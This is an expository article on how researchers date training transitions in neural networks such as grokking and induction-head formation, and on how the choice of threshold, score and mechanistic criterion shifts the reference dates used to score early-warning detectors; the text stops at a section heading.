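# What Counts as Ground Truth for a Neural Network Training Transition

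## Training transitions and reference dates

A training transition is a change in a neural network's behavior or internal mechanism that takes up a small part of the training run. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small updates called steps. At each step, an optimization algorithm runs the network on some training examples and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the network's errors. It then shifts the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Researchers follow a run by saving and measuring checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular steps. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network answers correctly. Test accuracy is the same measure on examples withheld from training, so it distinguishes a network that has learned a rule from one that has only stored the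 answers.

The average loss of a language model usually falls smoothly during training, but individual abilities can appear over a short stretch of steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives a practical reason to detect these transitions: if a little more training can produce a new capability, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. Several groups say they have built methods that detect or anticipate transitions. Testing such a method requires a separate way to determine when the transition happened.

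### Grokking and induction heads

Grokking is generalization to test data long after the network has fitted its training data. The usual example is modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers below P and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by P. With P = 113, the inputs 100 and 50 give 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture used in current language models) on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for P = 113 and tested it on the rest. They trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Every update used the whole training set, so an epoch here is the same as a step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

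Nanda and colleagues also worked out the algorithm that the trained network used, and from it built two further measurements, restricted and excluded loss, which began to change while test accuracy was still flat. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, repeated the experiment with 40 random seeds, which set the initial weights and other chance elements of training. Some runs converged thousands of epochs before others, so the date of the jump in one run is a poor guide to its date in another.

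The second case comes from language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The mechanism normally needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token, and the induction head uses that information in its search.

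Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked the formation of induction heads with an in-context learning score, the amount by which the model's loss is lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The score was below 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens of training and roughly 0.4 nats after about 5 billion. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms; 0.4 nats corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high for the correct token.) Over the same window, attention heads abruptly began to attend to the tokens that induction would pick out. Olsson and colleagues set the window's limits using the derivative of the in-context learning score, so their date for the transition is strictly the date of a change in that score. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that a sudden drop in loss accompanied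 the formation of induction circuits, in transformers trained on a simpler task. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation.

### Detectors and their scores

A signal is any quantity that researchers measure at successive checkpoints, such as test accuracy, the in-context learning score, or the weight norm (the overall size of the weights). A detector is a rule that dates a transition from one or more signals. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, built one for modular addition. At each step, they recorded the log-probabilities that the network gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. They fitted a linear model to how these values changed over a short window, and the detector raised an alarm when the fit's error exceeded ten times that run's baseline in two successive windows.

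The reference date is the date a researcher treats as correct when scoring a detector. Timing error is the distance between the detector's date and the reference date. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses the weight norm to predict how many steps separate 99 percent training accuracy from the later rise in accuracy on withheld data. Its average error was 17.7 percent over 26 runs, close to the spread of about 20 percent among runs with identical settings. Lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the reference date that follows it. A miss is a run that had a transition but no alarm in time, and a false alarm is an alarm in a run that had no transition.

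Wang and colleagues used the first step at 99 percent test accuracy as their reference date. Four of the five test runs that grokked had an alarm before that date, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. Six of the twelve runs that did not grok also had an alarm. A looser rule detected all five grokking runs and lengthened the median lead to 1,774 steps, but it also gave false alarms in eleven of the other twelve runs. A lead time therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. With five grokking runs, the estimates are rough (the 95 percent interval for the median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps), and on another set of seeds the same rule detected no grokking runs.

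Timing error and lead time are both measured from a reference date. Counting misses also requires one. In a smaller comparison by Wang and colleagues, the alarm went off in all four grokking runs, but only the two alarms that came before test accuracy reached 99 percent counted as successes. Moving the reference date a few hundred steps earlier or later could have changed that count for the same detector. To count false alarms, someone has to decide that a run contained no transition.

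### Onset, midpoint and completion

To compare dates from different signals it helps to put the signals on one scale. Let m(t) be the value of a signal at step t, m₀ its level before the change and m₁ its level afterwards. The rescaled signal is

s(t) = (m(t) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀),

which goes from 0 to 1 whether the original signal rises or falls. The onset of the signal is the step at which s reaches 0.1, the midpoint the step at which it reaches 0.5, and completion the step at which it reaches 0.9. The 10 and 90 percent levels are a convention. They avoid the exact start and end of the curve, where small fluctuations would decide the date.

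A common idealization of an abrupt change is the logistic curve, s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀)/k)), where t₀ is the midpoint and the time constant k sets how gradual the rise is. Solving for t gives t = t₀ + k ln(s/(1 − s)). Since s/(1 − s) is 1/9 at onset (s = 0.1) and 9 at completion (s = 0.9), these points fall k ln 9 steps before and after the midpoint, respectively. The width from 10 to 90 percent is therefore 2k ln 9, or about 4.4k. The table also shows where two higher levels fall on the curve.

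| Level of the rescaled signal | Distance from the midpoint | In steps, for k = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (onset) | −2.20k | −1,099 |
| 50 percent (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 90 percent (completion) | +2.20k | +1,099 |
| 95 percent | +2.94k | +1,472 |
| 99 percent | +4.60k | +2,298 |

The table shows how much this literature's terms can mislead, although real accuracy curves need not be logistic. Wang and colleagues call the step at 99 percent test accuracy "onset". *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026), a preprint on small networks, uses the same word for the first logged step at 95 percent. Under the 10/50/90 convention, both steps come after completion, and the 99 percent step comes almost 3,400 steps after that convention's onset when k is 500.

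Rescaling requires a starting level m₀ and a final level m₁. For test accuracy on addition modulo 113, both are approximately known in advance, because guessing gives about 0.9 percent and the ceiling is 100 percent. The in-context learning score has no such fixed end points. With a starting level of 0.15 nats and a final level of 0.4, onset occurs when the score reaches 0.175 nats. With a starting level of zero and the same final level, onset occurs at 0.04 nats, which the score probably reaches well before the window that Olsson and colleagues marked.

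The final level can be harder still, because some signals keep moving after the behavior has settled. Mehendale and Chopra measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses, in a small non-transformer network. It peaked near 116, stood at about 115 at step 20,000 and fell to 104 by step 100,000. The midpoint of the fall would therefore lie before step 20,000 if training stopped there, but after it if training ran to step 100,000. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) audits whether a metric read at the moment of grokking has already settled. Dates on the 10/50/90 convention are thus mostly assigned in retrospect, and a detector that has to work during training cannot rely on them.

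Every date therefore depends on a named signal. "The onset of test accuracy" is well defined once the two levels are fixed, but "the onset of the transition" also requires choosing a signal to represent the transition. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, the main fall in the effective rank of one weight matrix began on average 1,888 steps before test accuracy reached 95 percent and was steepest 905 steps after. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates "onset" by the defect, the geometric quantity its detector tracks, and the grokking step by test accuracy.

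Calling a training change a "phase transition" does not settle how to date it. In physics, the term means a change that becomes sharp in some limit, such as ever larger systems, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a grokking experiment usually has no such limit built in. That work requires an order parameter before the term is used, meaning a measurable statistic that is near 0 while the network memorizes and near 1 once it has the rule. It also requires the statistic to be connected to the mechanism and not only to final accuracy, which already assumes that final accuracy alone is not enough to date the change.

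### Checkpoint spacing and unfinished runs

Even for a named signal, a date can only be as precise as the record of the run. If checkpoints are saved every 250 steps and the first with test accuracy above 50 percent is at step 9,250, the crossing happened after step 9,000 and no later than 9,250. Reporting the first checkpoint past the threshold makes the date late by up to 250 steps, and by about 125 on average. Interpolating between checkpoints can narrow this range if the signal is smooth. If the spacing is wider than the transition itself (more than 4.4k for a logistic curve), onset and completion can first appear at the same checkpoint, and the order of two signals that change between the same neighboring checkpoints can't be determined.

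Mehendale and Chopra used this 250-step spacing for their transformers, and every run had already memorized its training data at the first checkpoint. Memorization can therefore be dated only to step 250 or earlier. This imprecision matters little here because test accuracy reaches 95 percent much later, between steps 6,500 and 21,000, but it would rule out any finer study of memorization.

The problem is worse for language models because saving and analyzing checkpoints of large models is expensive. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, so they treated the coincidence of signals there as weaker evidence. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three models of about a billion parameters, each with ten published checkpoints evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and acknowledges that closer spacing would separate transitions that appear together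 in its data. If ten such checkpoints span a thousandfold range of steps, each comes at about 2.15 times the step of the one before, so a change first visible at step 10,000 may have happened at any point after about step 4,600.

Some runs end before the transition occurs. Statisticians call the missing date right-censored. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines right-censored data as recording either the time of the event or the time observation stopped, whichever came first. For these runs, the stopping time is a lower bound on the transition date. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) covers the same problem for computer programs that hit a time limit, and notes that counting the limit as the finishing time biases estimates downward. Leaving such runs out of an average also biases it downward.

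An experiment by Mehendale and Chopra shows how large this second bias can be. They restricted one weight matrix of their transformer to rank 24, and four of five runs reached 95 percent test accuracy, at step 16,312 on average. All five runs in the comparison group reached it, at step 18,050 on average. The restricted group's average is some 1,700 steps earlier, but it leaves out the fifth run. If that run had the 25,000-step budget of the main experiments, its date lies beyond step 25,000 and the average over all five is about 18,050 or later, so the restriction no longer appears to speed up grokking. Mehendale and Chopra report the failed runs next to the averages and claim no speed-up. A median is safer here, since the middle of five dates is known even when the last one is not.

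Censoring also makes the false-alarm rate uncertain. Wang and colleagues stopped their runs at 6,000 steps and varied the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking takes much longer with weaker weight decay. A run with weak weight decay that has not grokked by step 6,000 might never grok, or it might have grokked at step 15,000 if training had continued. In the second case, an alarm counted as false might have been correct but early.

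### Three kinds of criterion

Researchers use three kinds of criteria to set reference dates for transitions. A behavioral criterion is based on the network's outputs, such as the step at which test accuracy passes a threshold. A mechanistic criterion is based on the state of an identified circuit inside the network, such as the heads that carry out induction. An analytic criterion is based on a mathematical solution of the training dynamics, which exists only for simplified networks.

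These dates may not agree. Barez and colleagues note that behavioral and internal transitions need not occur at the same time or be equally abrupt. In grokking, their example, the circuit grows gradually but accuracy jumps. A detector can therefore be early by one criterion and late by another. If the circuit is half formed at step 8,000, the alarm comes at step 9,000, and test accuracy reaches its midpoint at step 10,000, the alarm is 1,000 steps late relative to the circuit and 1,000 steps early relative to test accuracy. Which of these dates, if any, should a detector be scored against? And what does a good score establish when the reference date comes from the same signal that the detector reads, a practice known as circular validation?

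## Dating a transition by the network's performance

A behavioral criterion consists of a score, which turns the network's outputs at each checkpoint into a number such as test accuracy, and a dating rule, which picks a single training step from the resulting curve. Papers on grokking usually state the rule but use the score without discussing it, although changing either can move the date by thousands of steps.

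### From a curve to a date

Let A(t) be the score at step t, measured at a series of checkpoints. The simplest rule is the first threshold crossing, which is the earliest checkpoint at which the score reaches a chosen level c:

T(c) = min { t : A(t) ≥ c }.

This rule uses no data from after the crossing, so it can be applied during training. Its weakness is that one unusually good checkpoint permanently sets the date.

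A sustained crossing also requires the score to stay above the threshold. In the weaker version, it must stay there for a set number of consecutive checkpoints, often three. The date can be the first or last of these, and a paper has to specify which. In the stronger version, the score must stay above the threshold until the run ends. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) uses this version and takes the earliest checkpoint that qualifies. This date can't be known until training ends, and it depends on when that is. For example, a dip below the threshold at the second-to-last checkpoint moves the date to the last one.

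The steepest point is the step at which the score rises fastest, in practice the interval between neighboring checkpoints with the largest gain per step. Finding it requires no threshold, but differences between neighboring checkpoints magnify noise, so researchers have to smooth the curve first, and the amount of smoothing affects the date. The choice of horizontal axis also affects it. On a logarithmic axis, common for language models, the slope at step t is multiplied by t, which moves the steepest point later. For a logistic curve with its midpoint at step 10,000, it moves 50 steps later when the time constant k is 500, and about 750 steps later when k is 2,000.

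One can also fit a curve to all the checkpoints and report its midpoint. With the logistic curve from the previous section, the fit is

A(t) = A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀)/k)),

where A₀ and A₁ are the starting and final levels, t₀ is the date and k measures how gradual the change is. Miller, Gleeson, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring grokking with a fitted functional form in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, and used it to compare how sharply training and validation accuracy rise. A fit draws on every checkpoint, so a noisy one does little harm, and the midpoint can fall between checkpoints. The price is an assumption about shape. If accuracy stalls at 97 percent for a long time or falls back after rising, the fit bends to accommodate that, and t₀ and k shift with it.

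A final rule ignores correctness and looks for a jump in the outputs themselves. For an input x, let p(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to answer y at one checkpoint and q(y | x) the probability at the next. The total variation distance between them is

D(x) = ½ Σ |p(y | x) − q(y | x)|,

summed over all answers y. It runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), and the date is the interval where its average over inputs peaks. Researchers can apply this rule without knowing the correct answers, but it also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the ability. If a network moves all its probability from one wrong answer to another, D is 1 and accuracy stays at zero. If its confidence in the right answer grows from 60 to 99 percent, D is 0.39 although every answer was already right. The distance also tends to grow with the gap between checkpoints, so unevenly spaced checkpoints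 need a correction.

### How the score shapes the date

Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right. Correctness in turn depends on a continuous quantity called the margin, which is the network's raw output for the correct answer minus its highest raw output for any wrong one. The answer is right when the margin is above zero.

Suppose the average margin on the test set rises steadily from −10 to +10 over 20,000 steps, and the margins of individual examples are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Accuracy at step t is then Φ(μ(t)/σ), where μ is the average margin, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The average margin takes 16,000 steps to go from 10 to 90 percent of its total change, while accuracy goes from 10 to 90 percent in about 1,280 steps, centered on step 10,000. Accuracy jumps because an answer is scored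 as correct once its margin passes zero, and most examples have similar margins and pass zero at about the same time. Nothing inside the network speeds up at step 10,000. With a standard deviation of 2, the rise in accuracy would take about 5,130 steps. The date of the jump also depends on the scoring rule. If an answer counted only when its margin exceeded 2, the midpoint would move to step 12,000.

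Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made a related argument about model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these reports relied on all-or-nothing scores, and that the same models improved more smoothly when given partial credit.

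Their arithmetic also applies to training steps. If a network gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p to the power L. If p rises linearly from 50 to 100 percent over 10,000 steps, token accuracy is halfway through its rise at step 5,000, when only 5.6 percent of ten-token answers are entirely correct. The whole-answer score reaches its midpoint around step 8,660.

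*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses a 98 percent accuracy threshold for two tasks but scores them differently. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions, and the whole sequence has to be right. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply parentheses are nested, and each token is scored separately. The SCAN criterion is probably stricter. If errors were independent, a network would have to get about 99.8 percent of tokens right to get 98 percent of 13-token sequences right, though this conversion is rough because real errors tend to cluster.

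The reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that some jumps also appear in continuous scores. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) measured copying in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The score was the copy advantage, the improvement in a model's predictions, in nats, when a random sequence repeats. It rose from 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, after roughly twice as many tokens. Two checkpoints are not enough to establish how abrupt the change was between them, but the score has no cutoff, so the jump is hard to explain as an effect of thresholding. The in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used is also in nats, and it too changed within a short window.

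Continuous scores still give different dates for the same transition. As the probability of the correct token rises from 1 to 100 percent, its logarithm is halfway through its rise when the probability is 10 percent, earlier than the probability's own halfway point of 50.5 percent. A jump that appears under several continuous scores is good evidence that something changed quickly, but anyone who dates it must still say which score they used.

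### First crossings of 95 and 99 percent

The choice of threshold can greatly change the date of a transition, even when the score is fixed. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* tests this on 29 runs of a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97, with only the random seed differing between runs.

All 29 runs first reached 95 percent test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240, at step 2,998 on average with a standard deviation of 528. Twenty of them first reached 99 percent between steps 2,340 and 4,760. The other nine took between 5,700 and 46,880 steps, and 27,840 on average. The mean over all 29 runs, about step 11,000, therefore describes neither group well.

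The two thresholds differ by only about 226 test answers. The networks trained on 40 percent of the 9,409 possible pairs, leaving 5,646 for testing, so a network can make 282 errors at 95 percent accuracy and 56 at 99 percent. The late runs took up to tens of thousands of steps to close that gap.

The preprint traces the delay to an oscillation in the size of the weights, which shrink while the network moves from memorizing to generalizing. In the twenty early runs, the squared weight norm then settled at about 875. In the nine late runs, it overshot, fell to about 420 and grew back to around 1,000. During the regrowth, test accuracy stayed mostly between 95 and 98 percent, with occasional dips just below 95. A 95 percent rule dated the transition before the regrowth, but a 99 percent rule could not date it until the recovery. The recovery was slow because the norm grew back at roughly one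 eighteenth of the rate at which it had shrunk.

The depth of the overshoot largely explains the length of the wait. In sixteen runs, the norm's lowest point was between 70 and 90 percent of its value at the 95 percent crossing, and the median extra wait for 99 percent was only 0.07 times the delay between memorization and the 95 percent crossing. In six runs where the lowest point was between 30 and 50 percent, the median extra wait was 6.8 times that delay. So the two groups are the ends of a continuous range, which a strict threshold widely separates.

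The effect depends on the architecture. A two-layer variant with layer normalization (which rescales the activations inside the network) and bias terms showed no such split over 30 seeds. The 99 percent rule may therefore be harmless in one network and badly misleading in another, and a researcher can't tell which from the 99 percent dates alone.

The preprint treats the late dates as an artifact and uses the 95 percent crossing to test its grokking-delay formula on these runs. That makes sense if the question is when the network began to generalize. But for someone who needs 99 percent reliability, step 27,840 is a real date and step 2,998 is far too early. The preprint uses three behavioral dates: the 99 percent crossing for its headline results, the 95 percent crossing here, and the first crossing of 50 percent to calibrate the weight norm at which generalization occurs.

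### Reference dates behind three detectors

Three detectors from 2026 preprints claim to give early warning of grokking, and each measures its lead from a different date.

Wang and colleagues define "onset" as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99 percent. In their runs with a weight decay of 1, onset came at step 3,398 on average. They also used onset to help decide which runs to include in the evaluation. Runs with a weight decay of 2 reached 99 percent by step 1,528 on average, and they excluded these runs as cases of early generalization.

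*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires accuracy of at least 98 percent on three consecutive evaluations, because at the highest learning rate on the Dyck task, accuracy keeps swinging above and below the threshold and a first crossing could be temporary. The paper defines the transition as the first step at which accuracy exceeds the threshold for three consecutive evaluations, which could mean the first or the third of those evaluations.

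*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026), also a single-author preprint, uses the first checkpoint above 95 percent as the reference date, with checkpoints every 100 steps. ILDR is the average squared distance between the centers of different answer classes divided by the average squared spread within each class, computed from the network's internal representations of withheld examples. The ratio triggers an alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Over eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 950 steps before the reference date on average, with a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on the weight norm came 450 steps after it.

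Golwala concludes that the drop in weight norm is a consequence of grokking, not a precursor. However, the measured lag depends on dating grokking at 95 percent accuracy. On a logistic curve with time constant k, accuracy takes about 1.65k steps to rise from 95 to 99 percent. If k were 273 steps in these runs, a 99 percent threshold would move the reference date 450 steps later and reduce the average lag to zero. If the rise were more gradual, the weight norm would count as an early warning under that threshold. Changing the threshold would not change the order of the two alarms, so the finding that ILDR fires before the weight norm is more robust than the finding that the weight norm fires too late.

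In an invented run, test accuracy follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent, with its midpoint at step 10,000 and k = 500, and is measured every 100 steps. Accuracy dips to 94 percent at the checkpoints from step 15,000 to 15,400, then recovers for good. A detector raises its alarm at step 10,500.

| Dating rule | Reference date | Lead time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest point, or midpoint of the logistic rise | 10,000 | −500 |
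| First checkpoint above 95 percent (Golwala) | 11,500 | 1,000 |
| 98 percent three times running, dated at the first (*Early-Warning Signals*) | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| The same, dated at the third | 12,200 | 1,700 |
| First checkpoint at 99 percent (Wang and colleagues) | 12,300 | 1,800 |
| Above 95 percent until the end of the run | 15,500 | 5,000 |

When the alarm fires at step 10,500, the network already answers 73 percent of the test questions correctly, so anyone watching the accuracy curve would have seen the transition without a detector. Yet four of the five threshold dates, all based on ordinary published criteria, fall at least 1,000 steps after the alarm. Published lead times are therefore not comparable until someone recomputes them from a common date. A simple safeguard is to report the test accuracy at the alarm.

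### Relapses

First-crossing rules assume that a network keeps an ability once it has it. Hampton and colleagues checked this by training 50 two-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 for 50,000 epochs, with no early stopping. Half were ordinary transformers, and the rest had a modified design that, among other changes, forced the network's internal vectors to unit length.

All 25 ordinary networks rose above 95 percent, at epoch 18,368 on average. Twenty-two of them later fell back to 95 percent or below at some checkpoint, but 23 were above the threshold at the end. The modified networks crossed much earlier, at epoch 1,608 on average, and only seven fell back, but only 20 of the 25 finished above the threshold. If training had stopped soon after each crossing, the modified networks' worse final performance would have gone unnoticed.

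The relapses took different forms. In 19 of the 22 ordinary networks that relapsed, training accuracy also dropped to 95 percent or below after the crossing, which suggests that training had become unstable. Five modified networks ended with perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below the threshold. Hampton and colleagues specified this analysis after seeing the results, and they may have missed short dips because their checkpoints were 200 epochs apart.

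Requiring accuracy to hold until the end of training would overcorrect. An ordinary network that generalized at epoch 18,000 and dipped briefly at epoch 49,000 would get a date near 49,000, and one that was below the threshold at the final epoch, 50,000, would get no date. Hampton and colleagues recommend that future studies commit in advance to both a first-crossing outcome and a sustained or final-accuracy outcome. A study of detectors would then use the first crossing as the reference date and list the relapses next to it.

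### Thresholds relative to a run's own maximum

A score such as the copy advantage has no natural ceiling, so the threshold can be set relative to the run itself, for example at half of the run's highest score, but a single outlier can then shift the threshold. Howe fixed this rule in advance for the Pythia models and had to abandon it because an outlier late in training raised the maximum in one set of models. The rule had already failed in his earlier experiments on grokking.

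A single outlier can change the date of a transition if the date is set where the score first reaches half its maximum. Suppose a score jumps to 9.7 nats early in training and stays there. The threshold is 4.85 nats, and the date falls on the jump. If one checkpoint near the end of training scores 25 nats, the threshold rises to 12.5 nats and the date moves to that checkpoint. The 10/50/90 convention has the same weakness if it uses the run's maximum as the final level, so an average over a stable stretch is safer.

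Howe switched to an absolute criterion for the small transformers he trained himself. He defined the event as a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. This threshold doesn't depend on what happens later, and an isolated outlier can't trigger it. But it brings back an arbitrary number, and a model whose copy advantage levels off at 1.5 nats would never have an event.

### The case for and against behavioral dates

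The best argument for behavioral dates is that they record what users care about. A developer who wants to know when a model could first do a dangerous task needs the training step at which it succeeds, whatever happens inside it. Behavioral dates also require no theory of the mechanism. Two groups that disagree about how a network adds numbers can apply the same accuracy threshold, even to architectures that nobody has yet analyzed.

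The objection to dating a transition by performance is that the mechanism for an ability may form before the network expresses that ability. A circuit can be present while memorized answers still outweigh its output, or before the final layer can use it. Golwala suggests that the second case occurs in division modulo 97, where the ILDR alarm came 2,900 steps before accuracy reached 95 percent, compared with 400 steps for addition and multiplication. Each figure comes from one run, and Golwala says the explanation still needs confirmation.

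A network can also perform well without the expected mechanism. Howe wanted to use copying as a sign of induction heads, but his first artificial language repeated text in a way that let networks use position as a shortcut instead. He found the problem in a trial run and varied the distance between repetitions to remove the shortcut. With the original language, a threshold on copying could have given a date for the arrival of induction in a network that had no induction heads.

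## Dating a transition by the circuit inside the network

A mechanistic criterion can catch shortcuts like the one in Howe's trial run. The price is that someone first has to work out what the circuit is and how to measure it. They also have to decide what it means for the circuit to have "formed", because the word can stand for at least four claims:

- Presence: the circuit's structure exists in the weights or in the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for a given input.
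- Sufficiency: the circuit does the task on its own, with all other contributions to the output switched off.
- Dependence: the network fails at the task without the circuit.
- Removal: competing mechanisms, such as memorized answers, no longer affect the output.

Each claim can become true at a different step. A circuit can exist without affecting the output, and a network with two circuits that each solve the task does not depend on either one. The claim that a circuit is present is the easiest to overrate. Barez and colleagues describe many studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers trained classifiers to read facts such as sentence length from a network's activations. They caution that the mere presence of such information must be interpreted carefully.

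### How the modular addition network adds

The clearest test case is the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. After training, the network adds by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, adding 50 to 100 means moving 50 places on from 100, past zero, to 37, so taking the remainder needs no separate step.

The network does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix, which converts input tokens into vectors, supplies the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them multiply these values, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

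cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The final matrices turn these into a logit, or raw output, for every possible answer c. To a good approximation,

logit(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k and the sum runs over the frequencies in use. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

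This network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from both frequencies separates it from the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and remeasuring its performance. The neurons affect the logits almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Removing them raised it to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats of a uniform guess among 113 answers. So in the finished network the circuit is sufficient, and the network depends on it. The embedding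 matrix also contains a sixth prominent frequency that later parts of the network barely use, so a component's presence doesn't show that the network relies on it.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues follow the circuit through training with two losses, each computed from part of the logits. The logit for each possible answer is a function of a and b, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. Restricted loss is the network's loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed.

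Excluded loss is measured on the training data because memorized answers help there. A memorizing network should spread its answers over many frequencies, so removing five of them should raise the loss only a little. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network has started to use the key frequencies to get its training answers.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of squared weights and the Fourier sparsity of two weight matrices, which they measured with the Gini coefficient. This coefficient is 0 when all frequencies have equal weight and close to 1 when a few have nearly all of it. The four measures match the four claims, some more closely than others.

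| Claim | Closest measure | Course during training |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Fourier sparsity of the weights | Roughly flat to epoch 1,400, sharp rise between 9,400 and 14,000 |
| Sufficiency | Restricted loss | High to epoch 1,400, starts to fall before 9,400, keeps falling afterwards |
| Dependence | Excluded loss | Falls to epoch 1,400, rises until 9,400, then levels off |
| Removal | Sum of squared weights | Falls smoothly from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, then sharply |

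Restricted and excluded loss test their claims directly, since each is the result of an ablation. Sparsity is a poor measure of the circuit's presence because it also depends on everything outside the circuit. Suppose five of 56 frequencies have strength 1 and the other 51 have strength 0.5. The Gini coefficient is about 0.07. If the other 51 shrink to 0.1, it rises to about 0.41, although the five key frequencies have not changed. The sharp rise in sparsity may have come so late because it probably reflects the removal of what is outside the circuit as much as the presence of the circuit itself. The strength αₖ of each key frequency in the logits is a better measure of presence. Nanda and colleagues also plotted αₖ, and it grew over the course of training.

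The sum of squared weights is only indirect evidence of removal, because a fall doesn't show which mechanism is shrinking. Effective rank, which Mehendale and Chopra tracked, has the same weakness. A more direct test is to delete everything outside the circuit and see whether the loss changes. In the finished network, deleting every wave outside the key frequencies still lowered the loss by 70 percent, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Strictly, removal was still incomplete after 40,000 epochs. The remnant is negligible in absolute terms, so dating removal requires a tolerance for how much can remain.

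### Three phases and their boundaries

Nanda and colleagues used these curves to divide training into three phases. They call the first, from epoch 0 to 1,400, memorization. Training loss and excluded loss fall together in this phase, so the network is fitting its training data without using the key frequencies. Restricted loss and test loss stay high.

Circuit formation lasts from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. During this period, excluded loss stops falling and starts to rise, restricted loss begins to fall, and the weights shrink. Training and test loss stay flat, so neither shows the change.

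Cleanup lasts from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss drops suddenly, the weights shrink faster and sparsity rises sharply, while excluded loss levels off. Nanda and colleagues attribute this phase to weight decay, which favors removing the memorized solution once the rotation circuit can solve the task with smaller weights. The jump in test accuracy around epoch 10,000 therefore happens during cleanup, thousands of epochs after the circuit began to form.

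The boundaries are approximate. Nanda and colleagues read them from the plotted curves, where several signals bend at about the same time, and give no rule for computing them. Someone who repeated the experiment with another seed would have to judge again where the curves bend. A rule such as the 10/50/90 convention would help, but it would have to specify a linear or logarithmic scale. A loss that falls from 10 nats to 10⁻⁷ nats is halfway down at 5 nats on a linear scale and at 0.001 nats on a logarithmic one.

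The boundary at epoch 9,400 also isn't purely mechanistic, since the sudden drop in test loss is one of the signals used to place it. A detector scored against that date is therefore scored partly against behavior. The boundary at epoch 1,400 is more mechanistic, since it is placed where excluded loss starts to rise while training loss stays low, without using test loss.

These measures are of limited use during training because they depend on the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. Computing restricted loss at epoch 5,000 therefore requires knowing how the run ends. Nanda and colleagues also say that they lack a general criterion for predicting when the transition will happen. They note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

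### The prefix-matching score

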